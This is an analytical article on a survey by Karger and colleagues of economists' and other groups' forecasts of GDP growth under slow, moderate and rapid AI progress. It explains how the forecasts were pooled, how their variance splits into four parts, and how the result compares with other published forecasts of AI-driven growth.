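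The table shows each group's average probabilities and its median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
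| Growth, 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% forecast is higher than most official and private forecasts for 2025–2029, which cluster around 2%, but close to the recent average of 2.4%. It looks low given that they see a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. In their written comments, they most often attributed the low forecast to slow adoption, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

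In the rapid scenario for 2050, the economists expected 3.5% growth but more unusual changes in the labour market. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, and labour productivity to grow by 4% a year, about twice as fast as now.

The survey's design may have moved forecasts closer to historical growth and to one another. The forecasting screen showed a chart of historical growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much. The researchers also emailed people whose answers looked inconsistent, including those who expected AI to affect an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of participants. Respondents could keep their answers, but the revisions and the removal of some remaining inconsistent forecasts lowered the economists' forecast of 2025–2029 growth under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

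### Two ways of combining the forecasts

Respondents gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for overall growth and for growth in the rapid scenario. In their main results, Karger and colleagues took the weighted median of each of these three figures across respondents. Like quantile averaging, this method leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. They also fitted a normal curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gives a linear pool.

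| Economists' 10th to 90th percentile range, 2025–2029 | Median of each percentile | Pooled curves |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Rapid scenario | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |

Karger and colleagues prefer the first method for forecasting, citing the comparison by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler. They use the pool to study disagreement. A modeller who needs a distribution for growth in 2050 should probably use the pool too. In the rapid scenario, the pool's 90th percentile is 8.4%, compared with 7.0% from the first method.

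### Splitting the variance into four parts

People can disagree about growth because they expect different advances in AI or because they expect the same advances to have different effects. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the pooled forecasts to separate these two sources of disagreement.

They had asked for full ranges only for overall growth and for the rapid scenario, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out each person's forecast for the merged one. If someone gives rapid progress a probability p, then

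overall mean = p × mean if rapid + (1 − p) × mean if not rapid

and the last mean is the only unknown. A similar equation gives the variance.

If we draw a scenario at random, then a respondent, then a growth rate from that respondent's curve, the variance of that growth rate is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of the scenario means. As in any linear pool, the variance within a scenario is the average of the respondents' own variances plus the variance of their means.

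The part between the scenarios depends on D, the gap between mean growth in the rapid scenario and mean growth otherwise, and on P, the average probability of rapid progress. It equals D² × P(1 − P). Some of this is each person's own doubt about AI, and the rest is disagreement about how likely rapid progress is:

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

This gives four parts. The last column shows a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it.

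| Source of variance | How to calculate it | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | Average of their variances | 78.7% | 75.3% | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | Variance of their means | 16.1% | 19.4% | 3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | D² × average of p(1 − p) | 4.9% | 5.0% | 78% |
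| Disagreement about the scenario | D² × variance of p | 0.3% | 0.3% | 11% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being unsure what growth will be in a given AI scenario. Only about 2% of the disagreement between economists (0.3 out of 16.4) is about which scenario will happen. All the other groups in the survey showed the same pattern. The method can also give the opposite answer, as in the example, where A and B disagree more about AI than about growth within a scenario.

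Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% share. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The share is tiny mainly because D is small. The published figures imply that D is about one percentage point, so even large differences over AI change the growth forecast very little. If half the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half certain it would not happen, with D and the spread of views within each scenario unchanged, their split over AI would still account for only about 30% of their disagreement about growth.

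### Three choices that could have shaped the result

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about AI. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress are counted as agreeing about the scenario but disagreeing about growth. The economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, and the middle half of the probabilities they gave slow progress ranged from 17% to 60%. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, separating the scenarios would raise AI's share of the disagreement from 2% to roughly 10%, which would not change the conclusion.

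Karger and colleagues capped the pooled growth distributions at 10% to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. The cap hardly matters for economists' 2025–2029 forecasts, because even in the rapid scenario only 1.5% of the distribution lies above 10%. It matters more for AI experts, a quarter of whom gave a median forecast of at least 10% for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario.

Removing the cap would probably strengthen Karger and colleagues' conclusion. Suppose one person in ten expects 15% growth under rapid progress and the rest expect 3.5%. Capping the 15% forecast at 10% removes about two-thirds of their disagreement about growth. It also narrows the gap between the scenarios, but this reduces the part of the overall disagreement that comes from differing views about AI by only about 40%.

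The third choice was to drop forecasts that contradicted each other. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 40% chance, expect 8% growth if it happens, and expect 4% growth overall with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Uncertainty about which scenario occurs would alone produce a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the implied variance for the merged scenario is negative. According to the paper's text, 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions had this problem, depending on the question, but its detailed breakdown shows 7.0% for growth in 2025–2029 and 15.6% for 2045–2049.

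These exclusions mostly remove people who think rapid progress is likely and expect it to make a big difference. But including these people would not change the result much. If the missing 7% had all given rapid progress a 50% chance and expected 7.5% growth with it, AI's share of the disagreement would be about 6%, because they would also disagree with everyone else about growth.

The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two people who both assume rapid progress may expect very different AI by 2050. The decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about economics, and none of these checks addresses the problem. The result is therefore more convincing for 2025–2029 than for 2045–2049.

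### A dispute about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts this far apart differ by almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

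The forecasters assumed quite different technologies, which gives Cunningham some support. The 0.07 figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, a member of RFF's growth panel, who assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI could do everything within 20 years and got growth of 18% a year.

But some forecasts differ for other reasons. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, but their median estimate of 0.68 percentage points is almost ten times his because they used different inputs. These include what AI can do, but also how many tasks will be profitable to automate and how much money that will save.

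People who expect the same AI capabilities can also forecast very different growth because they disagree about economics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has talked of 10–15% growth.

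*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, varies only the assumptions about AI within a single model of the economy. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, while growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one.

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Karger's economists expected far less use of AI in the rapid scenario, where it would assist with only 24% of working hours. Much of the gap between 15% and 3.3% may therefore come from how fast people adopt AI. Cunningham himself lists adoption among the economic questions, so this part of the gap supports Karger and colleagues.

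Cunningham and Karger and colleagues are also describing different people. Cunningham compares forecasters who chose their own assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three scenarios. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs in the industry. Their result seems right for the economists they surveyed, but it leaves open why those economists disagree with people at AI companies who expect the economy to double in a year. Cunningham does not seem to have published a reply.

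### New probabilities for the same forecasts

Because the survey asked for growth under each scenario, anyone with different views about AI can reweight the forecasts. The economists' median forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% for slow, moderate and rapid progress. With their own probabilities,

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%

which matches their overall forecast. Someone who gives the three scenarios 10%, 45% and 45% would get 2.9%.

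| Probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| 38.6%, 47.4%, 14.0% (the survey's economists) | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 26%, 53%, 21% (economists in a later survey) | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 2.9% would make the economy about 10% larger after 25 years. The economists' growth forecast for 2025–2029 cannot exceed 3.3%, whatever probabilities are used. Anyone who expects 10% annual growth has to reject the economists' forecasts as well as their probabilities.

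This calculation uses medians where it should use means. The two are close for the slow and moderate scenarios, but some respondents gave very high figures for rapid progress, which pulls the mean for that scenario up. If that mean were one percentage point above the median, the 2.9% would become 3.3%, but the 2.5% would become only 2.6%. The calculation also assumes that economists who became more confident about AI would keep the same growth forecast for each scenario.

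The second row of the table uses the median probabilities from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, rescaled to add up to 100%. The panel answered a shorter version of the questionnaire in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. The difference may be partly due to who was on the panel, but Karger and colleagues also see early signs that people expect faster progress than before. The panel's growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%, as expected if the scenario changes growth by only about one point.

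AI in late 2026 is already more capable in some respects than the slow scenario describes for the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways, and human-run laboratories make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as evidence that the explosion has begun. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Robots are further behind, and none can yet take over the housework in any home.

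A 10% chance of slow progress therefore looks reasonable, but a 45% chance of rapid progress is harder to defend, because that scenario also requires robots that outdo most people. The three scenarios fit poorly when progress is uneven across fields. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which is roughly what has happened so far.

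### Newer surveys and their use in models

Later surveys mostly ask broader questions. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Of these, 54% expected AI to bring significant growth and productivity gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years (冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). The 54% figure measures the share of economists who expect gains but not the size of those gains, so a growth model cannot use it directly.

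EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on the March study, expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Surveys of the near future also show little sign of a boom. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that US macroeconomists expect growth to continue and think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. A scenario based only on AI capabilities can easily miss this risk to growth.

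Korinek and colleagues come closest to using such answers in a growth model. They surveyed US adults about AI and ran the answers through their model. The median respondent's answers matched a middle scenario in which AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030 and cuts cognitive employment by 4%. The 8% is presumably relative to a world without further AI progress, since ordinary growth would produce about that much in four years.

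On that reading, AI would add almost two percentage points a year to growth, yet the public in Karger's survey expected total growth of only 2.4%. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this gap. Karger and colleagues showed people a chart of past growth and asked for a growth rate, while Korinek and colleagues used a model to convert beliefs about AI into GDP. Most people have never worked out what their expectations of AI imply for GDP, so the two methods can easily give different answers for the same person.

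Budget models do not seem to use these expert forecasts yet. Karger and colleagues presented their study at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the US government's long-run projections, but they do not report that it adopted the results. The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the share of work that AI could affect and the likely cost savings to estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15 percentage points a year. The economists' overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 is already half a percentage point a year above their forecast for slow AI progress, so a budget model that adopted their views would project noticeably faster growth.
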